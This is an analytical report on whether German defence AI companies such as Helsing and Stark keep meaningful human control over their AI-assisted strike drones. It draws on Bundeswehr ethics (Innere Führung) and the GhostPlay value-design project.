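# Human-control claims of German defence AI companies

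## The companies, their weapons and the meaning of human control

A strike drone, which procurement offices call a loitering munition, is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, can search or wait near a target, and destroys itself in the attack. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use such drones, and German companies now sell versions that rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to navigate, recognise targets and steer the final dive. Helsing and others in the industry say that a human remains responsible for each attack. The meaning of this claim depends on how the weapons work and how one defines control. It also depends on a German way of thinking about soldiers and orders, because the companies' domestic customer is the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces.

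### Four companies

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021 as a software company. It moved into drones with a Ukrainian partner, which supplied the hardware for the HF-1 strike drone while Helsing supplied the software. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* puts HF-1 deliveries to Ukraine at 1,950 by July 2025. Helsing's own design, the HX-2, followed the HF-1 in December 2024. It weighs 12 kilograms, carries a payload of up to 4 kilograms and has a range of about 100 kilometres.

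According to Calibre Defence, the HX-2 uses AI for three functions. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone finds its position by comparing images from a downward-facing camera with a stored map. Automatic target recognition detects objects in the sensor images and classifies them, for example as tanks. Terminal guidance steers the drone to a chosen target in the last part of its flight, even if the data link to the ground has failed. Ukraine and the Bundeswehr are buying the HX-2, and British and French forces have tested it.

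Helsing also sells Altra, reconnaissance-strike software that connects sensors, operators and weapons. According to Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, the software merges live data from drones and human spotters into one picture of the targets, proposes which weapon to use on each target, and lets operators direct artillery and groups of strike drones together. Helsing (2024) said at the launch of its HX-2 drone that one person can control a swarm of them when they run under Altra.

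Stark Defence, a Berlin start-up, became known in the German defence trade in early 2024. Its main product is the Virtus, which Calibre Defence's *The OWE-V from Stark defence* describes as an electric drone of around 31 kilograms with a 5-kilogram warhead. It takes off and lands vertically, so it needs no catapult and soldiers can reuse it in training. STARK (2026) gives a range of over 130 kilometres and a flight time of up to 90 minutes. The Bundeswehr has ordered it, and Stark has supplied an undisclosed number to Ukraine. More recently, soldiers of Denmark's Intelligence Regiment in Varde have become the country's first trained Virtus operators, as hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported in December.

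Rheinmetall, a much older and larger firm based in Düsseldorf, makes guns, ammunition and armoured vehicles. Its strike drone, the FV-014, can fly for 70 minutes, watch a target and attack it with a 4-kilogram warhead at a range of up to 100 kilometres. The buyer is again the Bundeswehr, which expects the first deliveries in the first half of 2027, according to Rheinmetall's *Major order worth billions* (2026).

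Quantum Systems, from Gilching near Munich, is included for a different reason. Its best-known drone, the Vector, does reconnaissance, but attacks often begin with a reconnaissance drone, and some of the AI runs on it. The German army's special forces ordered the Vector in 2023, Ukraine flies it with German funding, and Romania chose to buy more in 2026. Ukraine's Arms Monitor explains in *Quantum Systems and Recce-Strike in Ukraine's Drone Warfare* that the newer Vector AI has the computing power to identify and track targets by itself.

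### From finding a target to hitting it

Finding a target and attacking it are separate jobs, often done by separate aircraft, with a series of smaller steps between them. In the first combat strike with a Virtus, in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region, a Vector detected the target and passed on its coordinates, and the Virtus flew there and attacked, according to a Quantum Systems post relayed in Militarnyi's *Tested in Ukraine*.

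UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes the steps of an HX-2 attack. Any sensor can find the target. The HX-2 then receives a report with the target's coordinates and a short description, such as a main battle tank in position, and the operator orders the launch. The drone flies to the area without a pilot and searches for the object in the report. When it finds a match, the operator confirms that this is the target to attack, and the drone then carries out the attack by itself.

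The engagement decision, meaning the decision to attack one particular target, comes at that confirmation rather than at launch or during the dive. When the operator orders the launch, the drone has a description and a location on the map, but the tank may have driven off in the meantime or a civilian lorry may have parked nearby. During the dive, software reacts to wind and movement within milliseconds, too fast for a human to follow.

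Before the operator confirms, software may already have picked the object out of a video stream, labelled it a tank and suggested the HX-2 as the weapon for it. The operator then judges a case that machines have partly prepared. Armies also want the whole process from detection to attack to run faster. Stark reports that a Bundeswehr trial linking Vector, Virtus and its command software Minerva aimed to cut the time between detection and attack significantly. A faster process can easily leave less time for the operator's confirmation, the one human step in it.

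### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from control engineering. In *The End of the Loop*, Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, recounts that a 1965 NASA review divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. For weapons, he takes the standard definitions from *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that argued against fully autonomous weapons.

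With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack. If the description above is right, the HX-2 works this way, because it does not dive without confirmation.

With a human on the loop, the weapon can proceed by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One example is the American Switchblade drone, as Markus Grübel, a politician, and Sonja Müller describe it in *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (responsible use of artificial intelligence). People set the area and the kind of target beforehand. The drone then circles, identifies a target and dives, while the operator follows on a display and can step in. Grübel and Müller see arguments for calling this sufficient human control, but they add that many people consider the Switchblade an autonomous weapon because it identifies and attacks targets itself.

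A human is out of the loop when a weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can approve or stop the attack. An example is a drone programmed to fly into an area and hit anything its software classifies as a tank, without sending images back.

People apply these definitions loosely. According to UAS Vision, Helsing sees the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator "on the loop", but the process described in the same article requires the operator's confirmation, which puts the operator in the loop. Calibre Defence, reporting on a Helsing press event, uses "human-in-the-loop" for the same drone. Perhaps nobody meant to distinguish between the two terms. DiNapoli's explanation for this kind of confusion is that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping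 a distance from the vehicle ahead. Similarly, an HX-2 operator mostly watches the flight but has to approve the attack.

The difference between a human "in" and "on" the loop can also depend on a single word. According to Militarnyi's *German Company Stark Defence Presented Virtus Attack Drone, Already Operating at Front* (2025), the operator of a Virtus has "the option of manual confirmation before impact", which is weaker than a requirement to confirm. In Forces News' *X marks the spot as Ukrainians keep Russian armour at a distance*, the operator commands the Virtus to attack or abort once a likely target comes into view, which sounds more like a requirement.

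Link loss is the loss of the data connection between drone and operator, often through jamming. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *First Danish soldiers trained on STARK Virtus attack drone* (2026), the Virtus can autonomously identify and strike targets even when jammed. This could mean that the drone only completes an attack the operator approved before the link failed, in which case a person was in the loop. It could also mean that the drone finds and chooses a target after the link has failed, with nobody in the loop.

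### Why approval is not enough

Suppose an operator supervises six strike drones late in a long shift. Within one minute, four of them report a tank, each showing a grainy shape with a box around it and a button to confirm. The software has identified targets correctly all week, and the operator presses the button four times. A human is in the loop because no drone attacks without approval, but the operator cannot tell whether the third shape is a tank or a tractor and has no time to find out.

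DiNapoli points out that the idea of a human in the loop sets no minimum for the quality of human involvement, so any press of the button counts. Diplomats and campaigners had met the same problem a decade earlier and responded with the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 coined, according to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. Human control is meaningful when a person has the information, time, understanding and power to decide, and others can hold that person responsible.

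The fullest early account is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. It starts from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is widely considered unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really exercise control. According to the paper, control requires technology that is predictable, reliable and open to questioning by its user. The user also needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the surroundings. Someone must be able to act and intervene in time, and both the operator and the organisations behind the weapon must be accountable afterwards.

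The tired operator lacks the information, and probably the time, that human control requires. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, makes this worse, because people check a system less when it has a good record. Helsing does not dispute this difficulty, and writes in its ethics statement that how well a human can scrutinise AI depends strongly on mental load, fatigue, the design of the interface and how reliable the AI seems.

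The standard of "meaningful" human control is vague. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept needs further definition, and they accept that existing weapons already limit human control. An artillery crew, for example, often cannot see what it fires at and can never call back a shell. The harder disagreement is about when human judgment has to happen. Article 36 has asked for control over individual attacks, while DiNapoli would let control come from various means at different stages, including the weapon's development. If limits on area, time and type of target are enough, a weapon might be under meaningful control without anyone approving each strike. But if those limits are not enough because a battlefield changes between launch and impact, somebody has to look at the actual target. The second view seems stronger for strike drones that wait and search for an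 hour or more, because a lot can change in that time.

### Innere Führung and the soldier who must judge

In Germany this debate is connected to an older one about soldiers' obedience. *Innere Führung*, literally "inner leadership", is the Bundeswehr's leadership philosophy, and it binds soldiers to the constitution, the law and their own conscience. It goes back to the planning for West German rearmament. In October 1950 former Wehrmacht officers met at Himmerod Abbey to discuss what a new army should look like, and one of them, Wolf Graf von Baudissin, pressed for a break with the old one. Wehrmacht soldiers had sworn unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler personally, and after the war, men on trial for atrocities pleaded that they had followed orders.

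Baudissin and fellow reformers answered with the "citizen in uniform", a soldier who keeps a citizen's rights, duties and moral judgment while serving. The Bundeswehr took in its first volunteers in 1955, and the idea soon became law. Under the government's bill for a Soldiers Act, superiors could give orders only for official purposes and within the limits of national and international law, and they were responsible for those orders. Soldiers had to obey conscientiously and at once, but they must not obey an order to commit a crime.

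That duty still applies. Section 11 of the Act, which is quoted in Bundeswehr teaching slides, forbids soldiers to carry out an order if doing so would be a criminal offence, and lets them disregard an order that violates human dignity. An air force school for non-commissioned officers teaches that each soldier, superior or subordinate, must independently ask whether an order is binding and lawful, according to the Bundeswehr's slides for the course.

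A criminal court held, in a decision summarised by the law journal HRRS, that a soldier must object to or refuse an order if the circumstances known to them convince them, or ought to convince them, that it is criminal. Guilt therefore depends on what the soldier knew and could see. This matters for AI targeting because a soldier at a drone control station knows largely what the screen shows. If they approve attacks without any means of judging them, there may be little for which a court could blame them, even though they gave the approval.

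Strictly, the Act covers orders from people, not suggestions from software, but Grübel and Müller apply its principle to software too. They argue that AI weapons are compatible with *Innere Führung* if humans keep responsibility and control, with the machine informing soldiers' judgment but not replacing it. In their view, soldiers should sometimes overrule the machine and intervene manually. They acknowledge that this is hard, because a soldier who thinks the machine is wrong may also know that people make mistakes. They want the Bundeswehr's ethics classes, which military chaplains mostly teach, to prepare soldiers for such decisions. They also suggest that AI support might have prevented the German-ordered bombing of fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, which killed many civilians.

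A company's claim of human control therefore raises three separate questions. Does a person approve each attack? Can that person judge well with the time, information and training available? Can outsiders check either of these? Outsiders cannot always check even simpler facts, such as test results. When the HX-2 and the Virtus passed live-fire tests in 2026, the German procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*).

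## What the companies say about human control

Outsiders can check little about human control over these drones, so most of what the public knows about it comes from the companies that sell them. Helsing has discussed it at length on its website, in press releases and at events for journalists. Its statements amount to four promises: Helsing will sell only to suitable democracies, a person will decide on each attack, that person will be able to scrutinise the AI, and the technology will be open to audit. These promises are separate, and any of them could turn out false while the others held.

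### Selling only to democracies

On its undated ethics page, Helsing writes that it puts "particular emphasis on determining the democracies we work with". It judges possible customer countries by quantitative and qualitative guidelines, and finds many of the decisions straightforward, though some need more context. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Helsing began with the Economist's Democracy Index, a ranking of countries, which helped little with borderline democracies or with the moral standards a country keeps in war. Staff now discuss such questions in company-wide ethics workshops, and the co-founders make the final choice.

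A sale to a dictatorship would break this promise. Contrary Research listed Helsing's customers in 2025 as Germany, Ukraine and Estonia, so no such sale seems to have happened by then. Borderline cases are harder for outsiders to judge because Helsing does not set out its guidelines on the page. It writes that its internal ethics processes must be transparent and standardised, but they may be transparent only to staff. If a customer's government turned authoritarian years after a delivery, it would still have the drones, even though Helsing had kept its promise.

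Rheinmetall has sold strike drones to a wider range of buyers. According to *Drohnen von Rheinmetall* (Enders, 2026), a critical study of the company's drone business, Rheinmetall teamed up with the Israeli manufacturer UVision, mainly to serve the European market, and the two companies have signed contracts with states inside and outside NATO. This does not show that Rheinmetall arms dictatorships, since several European democracies are also outside NATO. But alliance membership is a different test from the one Helsing describes.

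Even if a company chose its customers perfectly, that would not settle whether humans stay in control, because a democracy can decide, lawfully under its own laws, to let a drone pick its targets.

### A person decides on each attack

Helsing's clearest statement on human control came from Simon Brünjes, its vice-president of sales, at the company's first press day in July 2025. According to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), he told journalists that a human has to sign off each attack. If a drone loses contact, he said, it aborts and flies back to where it last had a connection, and a human has to decide again. He said he had seen targets near the front that were close to Ukrainian kindergartens and civilian traffic, and that in such places one wants "a human being making the decision and not the machine".

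He also said that Helsing could technically remove the human but had decided against it on moral grounds. Calibre Defence gives the same account of the event and adds that Western armed forces also demand a human in the loop. Helsing and its customers therefore choose to require human approval and could drop the requirement.

The promise of human control would be false if a drone attacked even one target that nobody had approved, or if a single confirmation released a whole swarm against vehicles the operator had never looked at. This is a clear standard, much clearer than anything in the promise about democracies. But evidence is hard to get, because the drone destroys itself and the army keeps any remaining records.

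Brünjes then qualified the promise. He said a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question. If the other side did not care about such moral limits, a country that could not match its capabilities might lose. He said one should be aware of these ethical questions but cannot lose a war over them. The defence ministry expects to send its new Helsing and Stark drones to Lithuania, where a German brigade is meant to deter Russia, Space War reported when parliament's budget committee approved the contracts. The Bundeswehr is therefore buying the drones for the war that Brünjes treated as a different question. It would be wrong to treat his answer as company policy, since he is a manager who was speaking in what Resilience Media calls a heated discussion, and a reporter paraphrased him. Still, it is the most candid statement anyone at Helsing has made on the subject, and it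 makes the promise sound conditional.

Helsing's newest wording on human control comes from November 2026, when it launched Clarity, software that turns drone, satellite and other data into targets. Helsing says that hundreds of AI agents work through the data, and that Clarity nominates a target only if independent sources agree, confidence is high and an operator confirms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*). The operator is supposed to check the evidence, pick every target individually and approve each hand-off to a weapon.

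That is more specific than "human in the loop", and a customer could test it. But the hand-off to a weapon comes before the attack. If Clarity passes a tank's position to a drone, the drone still must fly there and find the tank, and somebody may or may not look again before it dives. With an HX-2, the operator is supposed to confirm at that point. Clarity can also connect to weapons from other makers, and Helsing's promise about the hand-off cannot cover what those weapons do afterwards.

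### The person can question the machine

Helsing is more careful here, conceding that a tired or overloaded operator may scrutinise AI poorly. It adds that these are not theoretical considerations and that it has to build solutions every day. This is a promise of effort, which would be hard to prove false. Buyers and the public are likely to hear a stronger promise, that the operator's check will catch the software's mistakes.

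This stronger promise would be false if operators approved wrong suggestions about as readily as correct ones. Helsing already has a tool that could help to test this, a simulator for training HX-2 operators, which it showed at Enforce Tac 2026, a security trade fair in Nuremberg. According to *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026), the simulator can reproduce jamming, bad weather and different kinds of target, and it includes tools for reviewing a session afterwards. Helsing wants it to teach operators the system's limits and to help them decide under pressure. An instructor could mislabel a few civilian lorries as military vehicles without telling the trainees, and count how many they approve as targets. The results would give a buyer far better evidence about human control than another company statement.

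Helsing also promotes speed, which is harder to reconcile with careful scrutiny. When Helsing connected its Altra software to a command system from the Danish firm Systematic, co-founder Gundbert Scherf said the main aim was "less operators and more drones", according to the defence publisher Janes. Maxwell Adams, a director of product management at Helsing, spoke of missions running ten times faster.

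This need not mean that anyone judges less carefully. Adams was comparing Altra with one operator who flies one drone and reviews the images after the mission, so much of the gain could come from cutting out waiting and clerical work. Contrary Research reports Scherf as saying that Altra gives operators "more time to make decisions". If a crew spends twenty minutes on each target, eighteen of them collecting and comparing images, software that does that work almost instantly makes the crew about ten times faster and leaves its two minutes of judgment untouched. But if one operator has ten drones that all find something at once, dividing those two minutes among the targets leaves twelve seconds for each. Whether Altra helps or harms judgment depends on what an army does with the time it saves, and the phrase "less operators and more drones" suggests that at least some of it will go into more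 drones.

### The technology is open to audit

The last promise rests on one sentence on Helsing's ethics page, "we need to make the underlying technology understandable, transparent and auditable", which describes what sovereign democracies need to control the ethical trade-offs. The sentence states a goal and seems to mean that governments would do the auditing, so it may not help journalists, courts or human rights groups.

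Helsing's Clarity software has some features that support this goal. It records every decision with the name of the person who made it, and it runs on the customer's own servers. EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026) adds that the software links each assessment to its source evidence, and that customers keep control over their data and the models they deploy. An army with this software could look up who approved a strike and what evidence the system offered for it. Helsing has not disclosed whether any army uses Clarity yet.

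A name in a log shows who approved something, but not whether that person had two minutes or two seconds to decide, or whether the picture on the screen was good enough to judge. If the log holds little besides the name, it may even harm the operator, who becomes the obvious person to blame for an error that began in the software.

The AI itself is harder to audit than the human decisions around it. Helsing's *Software-defined assurance* (2024), a paper on how armies can establish that such systems are safe and reliable, accepts that AI creates new problems and needs more robust methods than ordinary software. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular instruction, but a trained network has no line of code that defines a tank, so testers have to infer its behaviour from many examples. Helsing also points out that armies will link drones and sensors in ever-changing combinations,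 which testers have to check as well as the parts.

Helsing's promise would be false if a customer investigating a mistaken strike could not reconstruct what the software had detected and what the operator had seen. It would also be false, at least as most people understand "transparent", if Helsing had the records and refused to hand them over. Helsing itself says the methods for auditing military AI still need work, so "auditable" is probably best read as an ambition for now.

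### Stark, Rheinmetall and Quantum Systems

Public descriptions of the other companies' weapons mostly cover performance. The previous section quoted two trade press articles on Stark's Virtus, one describing an "option" of manual confirmation and the other a command to attack or abort. Together they leave unclear whether the operator's confirmation is optional or required. Stark could resolve this by saying whether a Virtus can ever attack without the operator's command.

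Rheinmetall's description of its FV-014 drone similarly neither promises human approval of attacks nor rules it out. According to Janes, the company describes the drone as staying in the air "monitoring targets until it engages them". Read literally, this means the drone both watches and attacks, with no mention of an operator. But the wording may just be ordinary brochure language, which often describes missiles as "engaging" targets.

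Quantum Systems, which makes the reconnaissance drones that often find the targets, has used the most demanding term of all, "meaningful human control". Vito Tomasi, who runs its British branch, argued in February 2026 that such control remains essential. According to a Business Reporter press release (2026) summarising his article, AI filters the sensor data and shortens the path from observation to decision, while people supply context, moral reasoning and accountability. Tomasi adds that nobody can delegate questions of proportionality (the legal duty to avoid excessive civilian harm) and distinction (the legal duty to tell civilians from combatants) to "code alone".

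The word "alone" is loose enough that a system in which code does nearly everything and a person presses a button would technically qualify. Tomasi asks for ethical red lines and oversight mechanisms, but also for "regulatory agility". A reconnaissance drone does not attack, so a promise from its maker concerns the information used in the decision to strike. Quantum Systems would break that promise if it sent operators confident labels that they had no way to question, even if a person approved every strike.

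### "In" the loop or "on" it

The labels for the human role vary even for a single drone. The table lists descriptions of the HX-2 and the more general phrase from Helsing's ethics page.

| Date | Who chose the words | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Helsing, on AI in general | "human-in-loop" | Helsing |
| December 2024 | Gundbert Scherf | "full human control and oversight" | Helsing |
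| 2025 | An investor profile | "in or on the loop for all critical decisions" | Contrary Research |
| July 2025 | A journalist at the press day | "human-in-the-loop" | Calibre Defence |
| July 2025 | Simon Brünjes, in paraphrase | a human must sign off an attack | Resilience Media |
| Undated | A journalist at a briefing by co-founder Niklas Köhler | operator "on the loop" | UAS Vision |
| 2026 | Helsing's staff at a trade fair, in paraphrase | "human in the loop" | Barone |

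Helsing describes the human as "in the loop", both in its own text and through its staff at the trade fair. The phrase "on the loop" comes from journalists writing about the company. Both of the journalists' phrases come from one German trade outlet, hartpunkt, whose articles Calibre Defence and UAS Vision republished in English. Translation may also have affected the wording.

As the previous section explained, the attack process in hartpunkt's article needs the operator's confirmation, which puts a human in the loop, although the article describes the human as on the loop. With a human on the loop, the attack would go ahead even if the operator fell asleep, but here it would not. The article may use the term because the passage contrasts the HX-2 with drones that a pilot steers by hand, and an HX-2 operator only watches the flying. For normal operation, the difference looks like loose wording.

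Accounts of what the HX-2 does when jammed may conflict. At the drone's launch in December 2024, Helsing advertised it as immune to electronic warfare, which Janes took to mean that it could still search for, identify and engage targets after losing its link to the operator. Seven months later, Brünjes said that a drone which loses contact aborts and turns back. These statements could both be true if the early material described what the software can do and Brünjes described how Helsing configures it, or if they referred to different moments in the flight. Contrary Research writes that a cut-off HX-2 can "re-identify" targets, which suggests that somebody has already picked them out. On this second reading, the drone would abort after losing contact unless a person had already approved the attack. This is the most charitable reading and fits what Calibre Defence says about terminal guidance,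 but Brünjes, as reported, did not make this distinction.

Barone also mentions that the trainer's interface has several autonomy modes, which let operators move between highly assisted and more manual control. If these modes concern only the flying, they don't affect the engagement decision. But if one of them let an attack proceed unless someone objected, the same HX-2 would have a human on the loop in that mode and in the loop in others. The investor profile's phrase "critical decisions" is also unclear without a list of which decisions are critical. A company could be clearer by avoiding the "loop" terms and stating what its drone does when the operator doesn't respond and when the link is lost.

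### The argument for building them

Why should anyone who worries about such weapons want to build them? Helsing's founders have an answer, and it deserves to be taken seriously.

Helsing starts from the claim that free societies need people who are willing to defend them. Contrary Research recounts that co-founder Torsten Reil could not understand why Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018. Reil asked who would do this work if the best engineers would not. At a press day, he said that Russia makes or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year and puts most of them into storage, presumably for later use outside Ukraine. Scherf finds the European debate about military AI too fixated on risks, and calls restraint without the ability to act "nothing more than weakness" in Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*.

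Helsing argues that open societies which care about ethics cannot leave AI weapons technology to third parties. This is because somebody will build these weapons, and whoever does will make dozens of small choices that decide how much control a soldier has, such as whether a drone turns back when its link fails, whether the screen shows the evidence behind a label, and whether training covers the software's mistakes. A democracy that declines to build such weapons may one day have to buy them from someone who has already made those choices. An engineer who thinks operators are too easily fooled can design a better interface only if they take a job building these systems.

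Scherf also points out that jamming already takes control away from operators, who may see nothing on their screens at the critical moment. At the launch of the HX-2, Scherf said that electronic warfare had threatened to erode the ability to act and that Helsing was giving it back to operators. A drone that can reach the right place without satellite navigation may well leave its operator with more control than a simpler drone that drifts off course.

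Taken together, this is a good argument against refusing to build anything at all. But it is little evidence that a particular drone has good oversight, since a firm can sincerely believe all of it and still ship a poor interface. A more serious problem is that the argument relies on the threat from less scrupulous adversaries, which is also the reason Brünjes gave for perhaps dropping human approval in a bigger war. The more important it is to keep up with Russia, the harder it is to explain why human approval should remain if Russia drops it.

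### Whom the promise binds

Even if Helsing means every word, a manufacturer's voluntary promise does not bind the army that buys the drone. In September 2026, *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reported that the Bundeswehr's new AI concept distinguishes human control from human interaction. The defence ministry told Eckert that the decision to use military force stays with humans, but it also gave an example in which weapons lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human interaction, to rescue cut-off soldiers. A customer with this view could ask for a drone that needs less approval than Helsing's does today.

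Customers already decide which functions they use. Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* reports Brünjes as saying that Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian places such as kindergartens. Ukraine was more cautious than the product required, but another customer, or Ukraine itself if its situation worsened, could choose to use the function.

Helsing's ethics page says the company wants sovereign democracies to control the ethical decisions, which suggests that a manufacturer should not restrict how its customers use its weapons. This view has some merit, since few people would want a start-up in Munich to overrule an elected government on how its army may fight. But if customers have that control, Helsing cannot also guarantee that a person will decide on each attack. It can say that it supplies the drone that way and will not help anyone to change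 it. Brünjes said roughly this when he told journalists that the company had decided not to support full autonomy. That refusal has some effect as long as customers need Helsing's engineers to alter the software.

It is uncertain how long Helsing would keep to this policy. Reil said at the press day that the founders never want to sell the company to another firm, though it might go public one day. Staying independent would help keep the policy in place, but the founders could still change their minds.

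A promise about today's HX-2 does not automatically cover next year's version. UAS Vision reported that Köhler said at the briefing that the airframe needs little further development and that progress will come in software. If a tank crew spotted the incoming drone and hid behind smoke, the current version would probably miss if the tank moved. Köhler suggested that a future version could break off, wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. By then the tank may have driven away, and another vehicle may have stopped to help the wounded. Köhler's account leaves open whether the operator would have to confirm the target a second time. If Helsing decided that the first approval was enough, a software update could introduce that rule without any visible change to the drone.

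## How companies draw on the Bundeswehr's ethical tradition

Helsing justifies its work by appeal to democracy. The company twice calls the defence of free societies its "civic duty" in *Dedication To Mission*, the web page that contains its ethics statement. According to Ukrinform, co-founder Gundbert Scherf told journalists at a media day that Helsing grew out of a belief that European democracies face a growing threat. The web page mentions neither *Innere Führung*, the Bundeswehr's leadership philosophy, nor the citizen in uniform. There also seems to be no published statement in which Helsing's founders or staff appeal to the tradition by name, though one may well exist in an interview or a talk.

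The civic duty to build weapons, as Helsing describes it, applies to founders and engineers, who should use their skills to serve a democracy. *Innere Führung*, by contrast, requires soldiers to judge orders and refuse criminal ones. A company could fulfil its civic duty and still deliver an interface that gives soldiers no way to exercise that judgment.

Some of Helsing's other concerns, such as its worry about tired operators, are closer to the tradition. *Autonomy and trust*, an essay on the personal website of someone who writes as a Helsing designer, describes the AI as capable and the human as accountable, with an interface that must mediate honestly between them. In *The designer's role in ethical AI*, the same person asks whether operators will understand what the system is doing and feel the weight of their decisions, which an officer trained in *Innere Führung* could also ask. The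 missing term therefore doesn't show that Helsing ignores the tradition's concerns.

Others in industry do use the term *Innere Führung*. Bernhard Rohleder and Stephan Ursuleac of Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wrote *Innere Führung vor dem Hintergrund der Digitalisierung* for *Bundeswehr of the Future*, a Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung essay collection on responsibility and AI. They call the philosophy more relevant than ever and argue that defending its values takes agile structures and a digital mindset in politics, business and the armed forces. That may be true, but it is an argument for modernising faster, and it would support buying almost any software.

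### The attempt to build it into software

Yvonne Hofstetter has gone much further. She co-founded the company 21strategies and served as "value lead", roughly the person in charge of ethical requirements, for GhostPlay, a project funded by a Bundeswehr research centre to develop AI for military decisions in fast-moving operations. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky 2023) explains how the project is meant to turn the tradition into technical requirements. The paper's publisher, the Defense AI Observatory at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, is also part of GhostPlay, so the account comes from people with a stake in the method.

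The project's first step was to interview ten Bundeswehr officers in 2022, a sample that Hofstetter and Verbovszky themselves call non-representative. In its guiding question, the project asked the officers to help a "morally good Smart Comrade" emerge from AI, one that the Bundeswehr would willingly use and that would establish technology leadership. This wording assumes that such a comrade is possible and desirable, so it is not very informative that all ten supported the use of AI.

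The officers agreed that a military leader who uses an AI system is responsible for doing so, and one added that nobody could pass that responsibility back to a developer who wrote the program five years earlier. In return, they wanted realistic training and standards for how often the system may err in a given scenario. They also wanted to be free to choose whether to use AI, and one officer said that leaders should make this decision personally, without being ordered to use it.

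The officers agreed much less about values. Hofstetter (2022) remarks in *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt*, the German original of the study, that interviews with ten to twelve people often converge on the same terms, but these did not. A general said that some people would call it ethical "when we win and they lose". The same general thought the Bundeswehr would win by working at machine speed, which meant taking the human out, and added that this always causes great horror.

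### From human dignity to a countdown

GhostPlay uses IEEE 7000, a standard for handling ethical concerns during system design, to turn such answers into software. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, published the standard in September 2021. The institute's members voted on whether the standard should apply to defence systems, and according to Hofstetter and Verbovszky the result was very close.

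A team first settles what system it is assessing and where people will use that system. Hofstetter and Verbovszky imagine a "Smart Gepard", a retired anti-aircraft tank with a crew of three that AI turns into an uncrewed robot. The team must decide whether to assess only the software or the sensors too. If the data come from a network, it must also establish who supplies them. The place of use determines the stakeholders, meaning everyone whose values the system affects. A demonstrator mainly concerns auditors, parliament and procurement officials, while a Smart Gepard fighting in Ukraine also concerns soldiers, civilians and opposing governments.

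The stakeholders then examine the system through three ethical theories, asking about its consequences, the duties it might violate, and its effect on its users' character. One question about character is whether a Smart Gepard would make its operator careless, or make killing seem trivial because it happens far away. The value lead, who should withhold their own opinions, groups the answers under core values and keeps tables that trace each system function back to what a stakeholder said. Once the stakeholders have approved the tables, the team ranks the groups of values. The law, the manufacturer's mission and the manufacturer's "justified economic interests" influence this ranking.

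The team derives testable "ethical value requirements" from the ranked values. These may concern the technology or the organisation around it. Finally, the value lead identifies what could make each requirement fail, and developers receive system requirements to prevent this, with greater risks given more weight. If a failure would threaten a core value itself, however, the team may not trade that risk off against others, and the value lead carries out a separate technology assessment.

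The table follows one value through the Smart Gepard example.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder's statement | The AI must not act on its calculations without authorisation |
| Core value | Human dignity |
| What the value means here | A human authorises fire |
| Value requirement | A countdown shows how long firing would still be useful |
| Threat | The countdown is right for familiar data and wrong for new data |
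| System requirement | Developers ensure that it is also right for data they did not use in development |

Alongside the countdown, the display shows the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary, for example 98.9 per cent, and a button lets the human hand the engagement over to the AI. Developers might also have to publish the test data together with the system.

This improves on a general statement of principles because a buyer can trace the countdown back to a stakeholder's demand and a tester can check whether it works. The method also applies to one system at a time, so a manufacturer cannot use one company-wide certificate for all its products.

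But the table begins with human dignity and ends with the accuracy of a timer, and much gets lost in between. A countdown could pass every test and still make the operator's judgment worse, because it shows how long firing remains useful, not how long a person needs to think. Even if the probability is exactly right, 11 out of every 1,000 targets with that label are not legitimate, and the number does not help the operator find them. The example also includes no way to refuse. Presumably the operator lets the countdown run out, so a refusal on grounds of conscience would look the same as being too slow.

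The standard does not require a team to choose these functions. With the same method, a team could require that the operator sees the image behind the label, and that a rejected target stays rejected until a person selects it again. Both requirements can be tested. Whether the team thinks of them depends largely on who takes part. Civilians near the target and enemy soldiers are among the people most affected, but it is hard to imagine them approving the tables. The value lead, who in GhostPlay was a company founder, would have to speak for them.

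The study's title also suggests that AI can learn *Innere Führung*, which is in tension with its argument. Hofstetter and Verbovszky insist that AI is an object without consciousness or will, so it cannot act morally, follow a code in the human sense or bear responsibility. If so, an AI cannot learn *Innere Führung*, and engineers can at most build a tool that fits soldiers who have learned it. A colonel told them that AI suits *Auftragstaktik*, the German practice of giving subordinates a goal and leaving the means to them, because the superior fixes only the "what". But this comparison leaves out that a human subordinate can stop after finding that the mission has become criminal.

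Hofstetter and Verbovszky also leave open when the human authorises fire. They argue that a leader who sends out an AI weapon makes the decision at that point, even if the weapon takes effect much later. They consider unease about the delay psychological, because people prefer decisions with prompt results, and say the leader needs willpower to endure it. I suspect many soldiers would disagree.

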